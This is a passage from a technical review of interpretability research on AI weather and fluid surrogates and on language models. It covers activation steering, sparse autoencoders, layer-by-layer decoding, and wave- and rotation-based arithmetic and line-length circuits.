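An SAE with a fixed random dictionary should accompany each of these, to show how much of the result comes from sparsity alone. The first control would take the least work, because MacMillan and Ouellette have already trained an SAE on a GraphCast with random weights and would only need to run the cyclone probe on it.

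A more direct test would change how a storm develops without changing its initial winds and pressures. Removing moisture from the air might do this, since it made a strong hurricane seed die out in Hakim and Masanam's experiments with Pangu-Weather. Researchers could give GraphCast the same cyclone twice, once in moist air and once in dry air. If the feature only detects a vortex in the input, it should respond about equally in both cases. If it helps forecast the storm's strength, it should weaken in the deeper layers when the air is dry, provided that GraphCast also predicts that the storm will die.

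## What do steering and layer-by-layer decoding show about scientific models?

Researchers can steer a network without a sparse autoencoder if they have two sets of inputs that differ in the property they care about. They average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other. Fear and colleagues did this with Walrus, using simulations of shear flow, some of which stay smooth (laminar) while others roll up into vortices.

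### Adding and removing vortices

Walrus takes several frames of a simulation and predicts the next one, which then becomes part of its input. Fear and colleagues recorded its activations for 18 flows with vortices and 10 laminar ones. They chose the last of the 40 processing blocks, just before the decoder, which turns activations back into pressures and velocities. After standardising the activations, they computed

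$$\Delta_i = \mu_i - \nu_i$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average activation at position $i$ for the flows with vortices and $\nu_i$ the average for the laminar ones. To steer Walrus, they added $\Delta$ to the activations at every time step, with a strength $\alpha$, and then restored the activations to their original overall size.

Subtracting $\Delta$ from a flow with two large vortices increasingly weakened them as $\alpha$ rose from 0.3 to 0.5 and 1.0, until the flow was smooth. This is weak evidence, as the researchers point out. Walrus predicts how each frame differs from the one before, so an intervention that merely pushed those differences towards zero would leave the smooth starting flow in place. Adding vortices is harder. In a laminar flow, strengths of about 0.1 to 0.4 produced slight disturbances and the beginnings of rotation, and 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices.

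Unlike a direction in the usual sense, $\Delta$ has different values at different positions, so it contains something like an average picture of where the vortices were. When Fear and colleagues subtracted it from a laminar flow, the pressure changes were a mirror image of those from adding it. We would expect this from subtracting a picture, whereas removing vorticity should have flattened the pressure.

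Averaging $\Delta$ over all positions leaves one number per channel and no spatial pattern. Adding this averaged $\Delta$ produced a smaller and less well-formed vortex, even at $\alpha = 0.7$, and subtracting it no longer inverted the pressure. This weaker effect is better evidence that Walrus has a general direction for vorticity.

### The same directions in other systems

Fear and colleagues found two more directions, for diffusion and speed, in the same way. For diffusion, they compared shear flows with the same viscosity but a fiftyfold difference in how fast a tracer, a dye carried by the fluid, spreads. Adding this direction at a strength of 0.1 blurred the boundary between the streams, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. For speed, they compared identical simulations sampled at different frame rates. Adding this direction made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it made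 the vortex form later.

They then applied directions from shear flow to three other systems, at a strength of 0.1 and averaged over positions.

| System | Direction added | Main effect | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid heated from below | Vortex | Convection started earlier and grew larger | Pressure changed far more than the convection did |
| Compressible gas | Vortex | More and larger rotating regions, especially along shock fronts | None noted |
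| Compressible gas | Speed | Shock fronts moved faster | Rotating regions also appeared along one front |
| Reacting chemicals | Vortex | Moving spots turned into spirals | The system has no flow, so it cannot have vortices |

Subtracting the directions had the opposite effects in the first three cases. Without the averaging, transfer to convection failed, because adding and subtracting the vortex direction both increased it.

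Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract idea of rotation that applies to both fluids and chemicals. A simpler explanation for the spirals is that steering may only have acted like a small change in the parameters of the chemical equations, which can produce moving spots, spirals or mazes depending on those parameters. A random direction of the same size might have the same effect. The researchers judged the effects from pictures and did not compare them with random directions. *Does Text Steer Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) explains why such controls matter in a related setting. Surrogates that also receive a text description can become more accurate even if the text never changes, because the model's extra parameters alter the training.

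### Changed physics, a valid disturbance or a changed picture?

Fear and colleagues ask how steering makes Walrus turn a laminar flow into a vortex, but leave the question open. Steering might introduce a physically valid disturbance that Walrus then simulates correctly. It might instead make Walrus simulate different but consistent physics, or only make the output look more like a vortex.

The place where they steer narrows it down. No processing block follows the fortieth, so within one time step the added direction can only affect the decoder. Any later effect comes from the output returning as input. If $N$ is one step of the unmodified network, steered Walrus computes roughly

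$$x(t+1) = N(x(t)) + \alpha f(x(t))$$

where $f$ is the decoder's response to the added direction. Hakim and Masanam's heating experiment had almost the same form, with a steady push added to Pangu-Weather's output. The vortex could therefore be Walrus's ordinary response to a steady push.

Two observations fit this reading. Flows on the verge of forming vortices needed only a small push and kept plausible pressures, while flows far from that point needed a large push that distorted the pressure and velocity. In the compressible gas, the new vortices appeared mainly along shock fronts, where real ones tend to form, even though the same direction was added everywhere. But the reading also requires Walrus to amplify small disturbances as a real fluid would, and it may not. Selz and Craig (2026) found that none of the AI weather models they tested reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically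 consistent way. In some, small disturbances grew quickly at first, but only because of numerical noise.

The diffusion and speed directions are different, because they change how the flow evolves instead of adding an object to it. We can write one step of a simulator as

$$x(t+\Delta t) = \Phi_{D,\,\Delta t}(x(t))$$

where the diffusivity $D$ and the time between frames $\Delta t$ are parameters of the operator $\Phi$. A single frame doesn't show how much time will pass before the next one, so Walrus has to work this out from the earlier frames. It has good reason to represent such parameters internally. Steering could also imitate a change of parameter without touching any such representation. If it made every predicted change 20% larger, for instance, the simulation would run about 20% faster.

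The diffusion direction seems to affect more than the tracer's diffusivity. In these simulations the fluid carries the tracer but the tracer doesn't affect the fluid, so changing the tracer's diffusivity should not change the velocity or pressure. Yet adding the direction also smoothed the velocity and spread out the areas of low pressure, so it may represent smoothing in general, including higher viscosity. The researchers' file list contains only one simulation with high diffusion and one with low, so the direction may also reflect other differences between those two flows.

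We could settle this by fitting equations to the steered output. If $c$ is the tracer's concentration and $u$ the velocity, a real flow obeys

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t} + u\cdot\nabla c = D\,\nabla^2 c$$

We can calculate every quantity except $D$ from the output, then look for the value of $D$ that fits best. If steering changes only $D$, the equation will still fit, with the same new $D$ everywhere, and the velocity will still satisfy its own equation with the old viscosity. Software for this kind of fit already exists. Eos' *Unveiling What's Under the Hood in AI Weather Models* (2025) describes an algorithm, WSINDy, that recovered the known equations from simulated turbulent air.

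The early vortex is ambiguous evidence that steering changed the simulation's speed. Suppose a disturbance grows by 10% per frame and becomes visible when it is a thousand times its original size, which takes about 72 frames. If the simulation ran twice as fast, it would take 36. But if steering only made the initial disturbance ten times larger, the vortex would still appear early, after about 48 frames. A true change of speed would speed up everything else by the same factor. The faster shock fronts are better evidence of this, and plotting their positions frame by frame could confirm or rule it out.

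A second experiment would stop the steering halfway and pass the current state to a conventional simulator with the original parameters.

| What steering does | While steering continues | After it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a valid disturbance | The original equations hold, apart from the push | The vortex develops in the same way in Walrus and in the simulator |
| Changes the physics | The equations hold with new parameters | The flow goes back to its original speed or rate of diffusion |
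| Changes the appearance | The equations don't fit, whatever the parameters | The simulator soon destroys the added pattern |

These tests all use the simulated flow. Tests that use only the network's internals can show almost nothing. For example, in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained a probe to detect physically impossible events from a video network's activations. Adding the probe's own direction to the activations changed its answers, but a large enough addition was bound to do so. Adding the direction to layers after the probe had no effect, because later layers can't influence earlier ones in any network of this kind. Alam nevertheless takes this result as evidence of where the network represents physics.

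### Why rescaling doesn't shift a wave

Steering a wave raises a problem that doesn't arise with "more vortex" or "less vortex". In the cylinder flow described earlier, the surrogate can predict the right vortices at the wrong times, and *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* reports that rotating pairs of features helped, while rescaling single features made the error worse. A little trigonometry shows why rescaling is the wrong operation. We can write a wave that travels downstream as the sum of two stationary patterns whose strengths vary in time:

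$$\cos(kx-\theta) = \cos kx\,\cos\theta + \sin kx\,\sin\theta$$

Here $x$ is the position, $k$ sets the wavelength and $\theta$ advances with time. Suppose one feature follows $\cos\theta$ and another follows $\sin\theta$. If we multiply the first by $1+g$, the result is

$$\left(1+\tfrac{g}{2}\right)\cos(kx-\theta) + \tfrac{g}{2}\cos(kx+\theta)$$

This is a stronger wave with its original timing, plus a weaker one that travels upstream. Moving the wave on by a third of a cycle would change feature values of 0 and 1 to −0.87 and −0.5, but no multiplier turns 0 into −0.87. Adding a constant doesn't help either, because the difference between a wave and its shifted copy averages to zero over a full cycle, which makes zero the best constant. This probably explains why the optimised constants had no effect.

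To find suitable pairs of features, the researchers averaged each feature over the whole mesh and estimated its phase at every moment. The features in one selected pair were 89 degrees apart in phase, almost a quarter of a cycle. Before rotating the pair, the researchers subtracted each feature's average over time. They let the rotation angle change slowly because a surrogate's timing error can grow during a forecast.

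Rescaling features doesn't fail as badly as the reported rise in error suggests. Multiplying every feature by 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, so the best multipliers can't do worse than no steering. The search must have failed to find them.

Rotation had only slightly lower squared error than predicting zero everywhere, but squared error penalises a wave at the wrong time more than no wave. Correlation with the target is more informative, and it rose from about 0.34 to 0.47. The SAE's advantage over principal components was fairly robust, since even the worst of its fifteen settings reduced squared error by 21.3%, more than the best setting for principal components. However, the target was the surrogate's own forecast shifted by eight frames, and nobody has yet shown that the method can correct a surrogate whose timing has drifted from a real flow.

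### Reading a forecast halfway through

Steering changes the activations to see what happens to the output. Another method leaves them alone and asks what the forecast would be if the network stopped early. Most AI weather models consist of an encoder, which turns the weather into activations, a series of blocks, and a decoder. Each block adds a correction to the activations:

$$X_{i+1} = X_i + F_i(X_i)$$

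We can pass any intermediate $X_i$ to the decoder and look at the resulting weather map. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, 2026) tried this on three models: GraphCast, Aurora, and ArchesWeather, which has a coarser grid and took far less computation to train. The early maps showed traces of the models' internal grids and impossibly large values. One reason is that the corrections add up, so the average activation shifts from block to block. Another is that different blocks can express the same information in different coordinates, and the decoder has learned only the last block's coordinates.

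They therefore fitted a translator for each depth, which multiplies the activations by a table and adds a constant list:

$$\hat X_{\text{final}} = W_i X_i + b_i$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for language models. Beylich and colleagues chose $W_i$ and $b_i$ to match the final activations as closely as possible in forecasts for 2020, using the same translator at every point on the globe. Aurora and ArchesWeather switch to coarser grids and back, so some of their blocks need two or three translators in a row, with the model's own resizing steps in between.

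Beylich and colleagues then decoded 48 forecasts at every depth. Each decoded map is a forecast for the same moment, so depth in the network doesn't correspond to time in the atmosphere. The error fell with almost every block. Air pressure was fairly accurate from the beginning, while humidity improved most in the last blocks.

The corrections also became finer with depth. The table gives the average wavenumber (the number of waves that fit around the globe) of the first and last corrections.

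| Model | Blocks | Time step | Pressure pattern at about 5.5 km | Wind near the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 16 | 6 hours | 13 to 71 | 50 to 69 |
| Aurora | 48 | 6 hours | 27 to 107 | 72 to 357 |
| ArchesWeather | 32 | 24 hours | 12 to 25 | 18 to 37 |

GraphCast's pressure pattern changed from waves about 3,000 km long to waves under 600 km. The largest corrections to the height of the pressure surface shrank from about 30 metres to 4. The progression was smooth in GraphCast, but in the other two models it partly restarted whenever the grid changed. Aurora jumped back to larger scales when it entered its coarsest grid, so the order of scales depends partly on the model's design.

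Beylich and colleagues also checked whether the wind balanced the pressure, as it roughly does in the real atmosphere away from the equator. They measured the unbalanced part of the wind as a fraction of the balanced part. For patterns larger than about 1,000 km, the fraction was 0.2 or less from the start in GraphCast and Aurora, and fell from 0.3 to 0.2 in ArchesWeather. For smaller patterns, it began higher and fell by about 30% through each model. So large patterns are already nearly balanced when they first appear, and later blocks bring the small ones closer to balance.

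In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, offer an ambitious explanation. They treat the blocks as small steps of a differential equation and suggest that the activations descend towards the minimum of a learned quantity, which they call a free energy. They expect the largest steps to come first and to affect the largest scales. The observed order fits this explanation but supports it only weakly. Most of the variation in the atmosphere is at large scales, so any network that reduces its error quickly would deal with those first.

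### How much of the forecast does the translator make?

The most surprising result came from skipping all the blocks, without which distant places cannot exchange information. With only the encoder, a translator and the decoder, GraphCast's squared error for most variables was 30–70% of the error from assuming that nothing changes. The figures were 50–85% for Aurora and 60–80% for ArchesWeather. The predicted changes in the pressure pattern correlated with the full model's at 0.82 for GraphCast and 0.61 for the other two. Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoder and decoder make a substantial part of the forecast themselves.

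But they fitted the translator to predict the final activations, which contain the forecast. Suppose an encoder stores only the last two temperatures at each place, 10 and 12 degrees, and the later blocks extrapolate to 14. A translator can learn the rule "twice the second minus the first" and also get 14. The map decoded from the encoder's output would then show a good forecast, even though the network only computes the forecast in later blocks.

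Waves are just as easy. If $x$ is the departure from the average at one place and a wave advances by an angle $\omega$ per time step, then

$$x[n+1] = 2\cos(\omega)\,x[n] - x[n-1]$$

This rule moves the wave forward without any information from neighbouring places. Air pressure also has a tide that repeats every twelve hours, so the tide's value six hours from now equals its value six hours ago. Beylich and colleagues saw this tide in the forecasts that GraphCast and Aurora made without their blocks. Both models receive the weather from six hours ago, and a translator could produce the tide by copying the pressure from that input.

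The translators, however, are linear and can't move information from one place to another. The error at each depth therefore measures how much of the final activations a fixed, local, linear rule can't recover from the current ones. Since this error falls with depth, the blocks must be contributing something the translators can't. This is true whether or not the encoder produces any of the forecast.

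Translators might also make the early maps look smoother than they should. If a front could equally well be in either of two places, the estimate with the least squared error is a blurred average of both. Craig and colleagues measured the scale of the changes directly in the activations and found the same progression from large to small in three versions of GraphCast, so the coarse-to-fine order doesn't depend on the translators. The order in which scales come into balance has no such independent check.

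The same caution applies to *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026), in which Tempest, Beylich and Craig found directions in a small version of GraphCast that seem to follow waves in the pressure pattern and humidity over Africa. After translation, some channels looked almost the same at block 4 as at block 16. GraphCast may form these patterns early, but the similarity could also come from the translator, which is designed to make earlier blocks resemble the last one.

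Researchers have had a similar argument about language models. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues object that translators tend to skip to the final answer and miss the intermediate steps. But *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the early readings reflect information in the layers rather than a bias from training the translators. In a weather model both could be true, because the layer contains the last two temperatures and the translator turns them into a forecast.

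Belrose and colleagues tested whether their translators used the same information as the model. They removed directions one at a time from one layer of a small language model, and the directions that most affected the translated prediction also tended to most affect the model's own output (rank correlation 0.89). Beylich and colleagues report no such test. Gurnee and colleagues replace the fitted table with the average Jacobian from the layer to the final activations, which describes how the later layers transform a small change at that layer.

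Neither test would show whether the encoder or the translator produces the first forecast. One could test this by fitting a translator directly to the two input weather maps around each point. If its forecasts were as good as those from $X_0$, a simple linear rule would account for the result. If they were much worse, the encoder must be doing some of the forecasting.

### Which tools carried over

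All three tools came from work on language models, and each needed some adaptation.

| Tool | Adaptation | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting average activations | Average over positions before using the direction in another system | Which directions change the flow, or how fast it evolves |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Rotate pairs of features to shift a wave | Which activations carry a moving pattern |
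| Layer-by-layer decoding | Fit translators, with extra ones where the grid changes | How early a simple rule can recover each part of the forecast |

Adjusting single features was enough to strengthen or weaken a cyclone in GraphCast. A cyclone is a compact object that can clearly be stronger or weaker. In Walrus, SAE features were hard to interpret even in shear flow, the system where subtracting averages worked. At least in Walrus, concept-finding tools seem to work better when the researcher chooses the contrast in advance.

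Steering and rotation help somewhat with matching internal parts, because researchers use them to change activations and observe the effect. None of the three tools gives the rule by which a block computes its correction, so none reproduces the operator. Steering a parameter could come closest. If the diffusion direction passed the equation test, researchers could measure how $D$ depends on $\alpha$ and then predict the steered flow with an ordinary simulator, including for flows not used to find the direction.

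## Do language models also compute in this way?

These concept-finding tools come from work on language models, which also have to add numbers and keep track of lengths. Researchers who studied these abilities found waves and rotations in the models' computations.

### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It memorised these first, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also began to answer the other pairs correctly.

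Each number reaches the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes between 4 and 6. Nanda and colleagues found that training had turned each number $a$ into a few waves, $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$, and $p$ is 113. This places the numbers around a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network does by multiplying waves:

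$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

The score is highest when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, which is true only of the right answer.

Take $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$. The sum is 9, so the answer is 2. With $k = 1$, each step around the circle is 51.4 degrees, which puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The first formula gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The scores are:

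| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wave ($k=1$) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Three waves added ($k=1,2,3$) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The trained network used five waves. Extra waves widen the gap between the right answer's score and the others. With $p = 113$, a single wave would score the right answer only 0.0015 above the next-highest answer.

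A weighted sum of five such cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly.

This is an operator in the same sense as a filter. We can write 5 as an impulse at position 5 in a list of seven entries, and 4 as an impulse at position 4. If positions wrap around at the end of the list, the convolution of the two is an impulse at position 2. The network computes this convolution by multiplying in the frequency domain, as a Fourier neural operator does, but it leaves out most of the frequencies.

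Networks trained to multiply modulo $p$ seemed to work differently, because their weights contained nearly every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, and in this order multiplying two numbers means adding their positions. For example, 5 is fifth and 4 is fourth, so their positions add up to 9. The list has six numbers, so 9 wraps around to 3, and the third number is 6, which is the remainder when 5 × 4 = 20 is divided by 7. With the numbers ordered this way, the weights again contain only a few frequencies. The hidden units of DEERNet also had to be sorted before anybody could read them, but that order came from a preference for smooth signals, while the order for multiplication comes from the mathematics of the task.

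### Two accounts of addition in larger models

A network that learns only modular addition might be a special case, so Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three general language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, add two numbers below 100. They propose that these models represent a number on a kind of helix, which combines the number's size with its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the number 37 is at position 7 and 25 is at position 5. Rotating 5 steps from position 7 gives position 2, the last digit of the sum, 62. The circle with period 100 shows roughly how large the answer is.

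To test this, they gave GPT-J a problem with one number changed, replaced the activations for that number with those for the original one, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. Activations rebuilt from the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the real ones, compared with 73% for the same number of principal components and 37% for a polynomial. They also replaced the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons (single units in a layer with a nonlinear function) with fitted waves, which gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. But they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the one for $a+b$, so the rotation remained a hypothesis.

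In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded instead that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules followed by different neurons. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for arithmetic in the middle and later layers of Llama3-8B. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. In the problem 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to a particular remainder. Each raises the score of the right answer a little, and together they give it the highest score.

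They could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one kind of rule. When they silenced all the neurons for one kind, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. But the labels are fairly loose. A neuron counted as following a rule if a little over 60% of the problems matched, so it may also do a good deal that its label doesn't describe.

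The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 3 follows a rule, and its activity also repeats with a period of 10. Nikankin and colleagues stress that the rules combine in no particular order, but the same is true of adding arrows in a plane. The important question is whether the neurons' contributions add up to an arrow that points at the answer.

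### Six months after August

One layer of Llama-3.1-8B does. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14, as it would for ordinary numbers, and later layers convert 14 into February. It does not rotate August by six steps, even though it represents months on a circle of period 12. When they took the part of the activations that carries the sum in "6+8=" and copied it into a different question about months, the model tended to answer February.

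They traced the sum to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Silencing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron adds an arrow to the plane for its own period, and the arrows in a plane add up to one that points at the answer. For 18 + 4 = 22, the arrows for period 10 add up to one that points to 2. A neuron therefore looks like a heuristic when examined alone, even though its group computes a position on a circle.

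The neurons in this model also multiply two quantities. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one quantity that depends mainly on the first input and another that depends mainly on the second. The formula for $\cos w(a+b)$ needs such products. In ordinary addition, both quantities depend on both inputs, so the match with the formula is less clear. Feucht and colleagues could also steer the answer by changing the waves, but only by making them ten times larger than normal, which suggests that later layers use other information too.

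This reconciles the two accounts for addition in one model. Nikankin and colleagues also covered multiplication and division, where the helix does less well. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, the helix achieved 66% of the full effect, compared with 85% for principal components. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) describe separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. A wave of period 10 would explain the units, but the tens digit also depends on whether the units carry. Not every model represents numbers as waves. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports OLMo 2 32B as an exception.

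*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general circuit for addition is a reason to trust Llama-3.1-8B on sums it has never seen, as long as the circuit controls the output. The circuit doesn't always do so. Feucht and colleagues took questions about months that the model had answered wrongly and copied the activations into an addition problem. In 63% of these tests, the model then gave the correct sum, so it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

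### Where to break a line

Code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a language model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. It receives words or parts of words without being told how many characters they contain. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, does this. In the paper's main example, a line can hold 50 characters and already has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space and full stop, so the model starts a new line. If the next word is "tin" instead, the model stays on the same line.

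Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. When, within those six dimensions, they replaced the average for the true count with that for another count, the model's line-break predictions changed accordingly.

A curve that bends through several dimensions is a better way to store the count than a straight line. It keeps neighbouring counts distinct with activations of similar size, and the model can rotate it. On a straight line, keeping 150 points far enough apart would require enormous activations for high counts.

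The rotation happens in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier words. A head multiplies the current activations by one table and the activations at each earlier position by another. The dot product of the results determines how much the head draws on that earlier position. The activations at the previous line break contain the line's width, on a separate curve. In certain heads, the two tables rotate the curves so that a count $i$ lines up with a width slightly larger than $i$. Before this step, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, matching pairs have a similarity of almost 1.

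Suppose that the curves were simply sets of circles, although the real ones are less regular. The dot product of a count $i$ and a width $k$ would then be

$$\sum_w \cos w(i + \varepsilon - k)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the head's offset. This has the same form as the score in modular addition. With an offset of 8, a count of 42 matches a width of 50, and a count of 62 matches a width of 70, so one rotation works for lines of any width.

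A single head is not precise enough, since one of them responds in much the same way with 5 characters left as with 17. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and the total distinguishes all the distances that matter. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie along perpendicular directions, so a threshold on a weighted sum can determine whether the word fits.

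Gurnee and colleagues also used their explanation to look for failures. They noticed that some of the heads that look back to the previous line break also respond to "@@", which marks positions in lists of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

### One curve or ten features

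The researchers found this curve using a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. This variant has ten features for the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and so on. Two or three are active at a time, and together they reproduce the curve well.

To describe the comparison of count and width in terms of these features, we need to list how strongly each count feature matches each width feature. With ten of each, that is a hundred numbers per head. If we describe the same operation as a rotation, we need only the two curves and an offset. Both descriptions are correct and we can translate one into the other, as with the system that could be described as either two memories or a loop. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the first description a "complexity tax".

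Splitting the curve among several features also makes steering harder, for the same reason that rescaling single features couldn't shift a wave in a fluid. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out that changing a single feature pushes the activations off the curve. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that splitting a curve among more features can slightly reduce an SAE's training loss.

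Still, the features made the discovery possible by showing Gurnee and colleagues which quantities to look for. They had begun with probes and made little progress, because they didn't know that the model keeps the count separate from the width, or that it stores the width at the line breaks.

Two later studies looked for similar curves in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found smooth, ordered curves in models such as Llama3.1-8B, where three dimensions captured 97% of the variation. However, every line in its test text had a maximum width of 150 characters, so the number of characters so far always determined the number left, and the test can't show which of them a model represents. The study also didn't examine the attention heads.

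In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested other ordered quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. For the depth of nested brackets, a single dimension captured over 90% of the variation. This is weaker evidence for a curve than it sounds, because in the example they show, depth 0 differs from the rest while depths 2 to 10 look nearly identical. The size of numbers in ordinary text formed no orderly curve. Some heads in Qwen3-4B rearranged the representation of code indentation while keeping its order, as the line-breaking heads do, but Bassi and Tomar didn't test whether the model's output depends on this rearrangement.

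### Named quantities and the steps between them

In both addition and line breaking, the quantities have ordinary names, such as a number, a sum, a character count and a line width, and concept-finding tools can detect them. A simple probe on an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku explains 98.5% of the variance in the character count. But the probe doesn't show how the model compares the count with the width. For that we need the rotation, which would mean little if we didn't know that one curve stands for a count and the other for a width. A full explanation of these abilities therefore needs both concepts and operators.

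The evidence covers only a few numerical tasks, in models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Koopman analysis treats a language model's layers as an operator on any task, but it has not yet produced parts that people can interpret. Even in the aluminum example, the rotation explains only how the model computes that eight characters are left. The model must also predict that the next word is "aluminum", and Gurnee and colleagues explained that step entirely with features.
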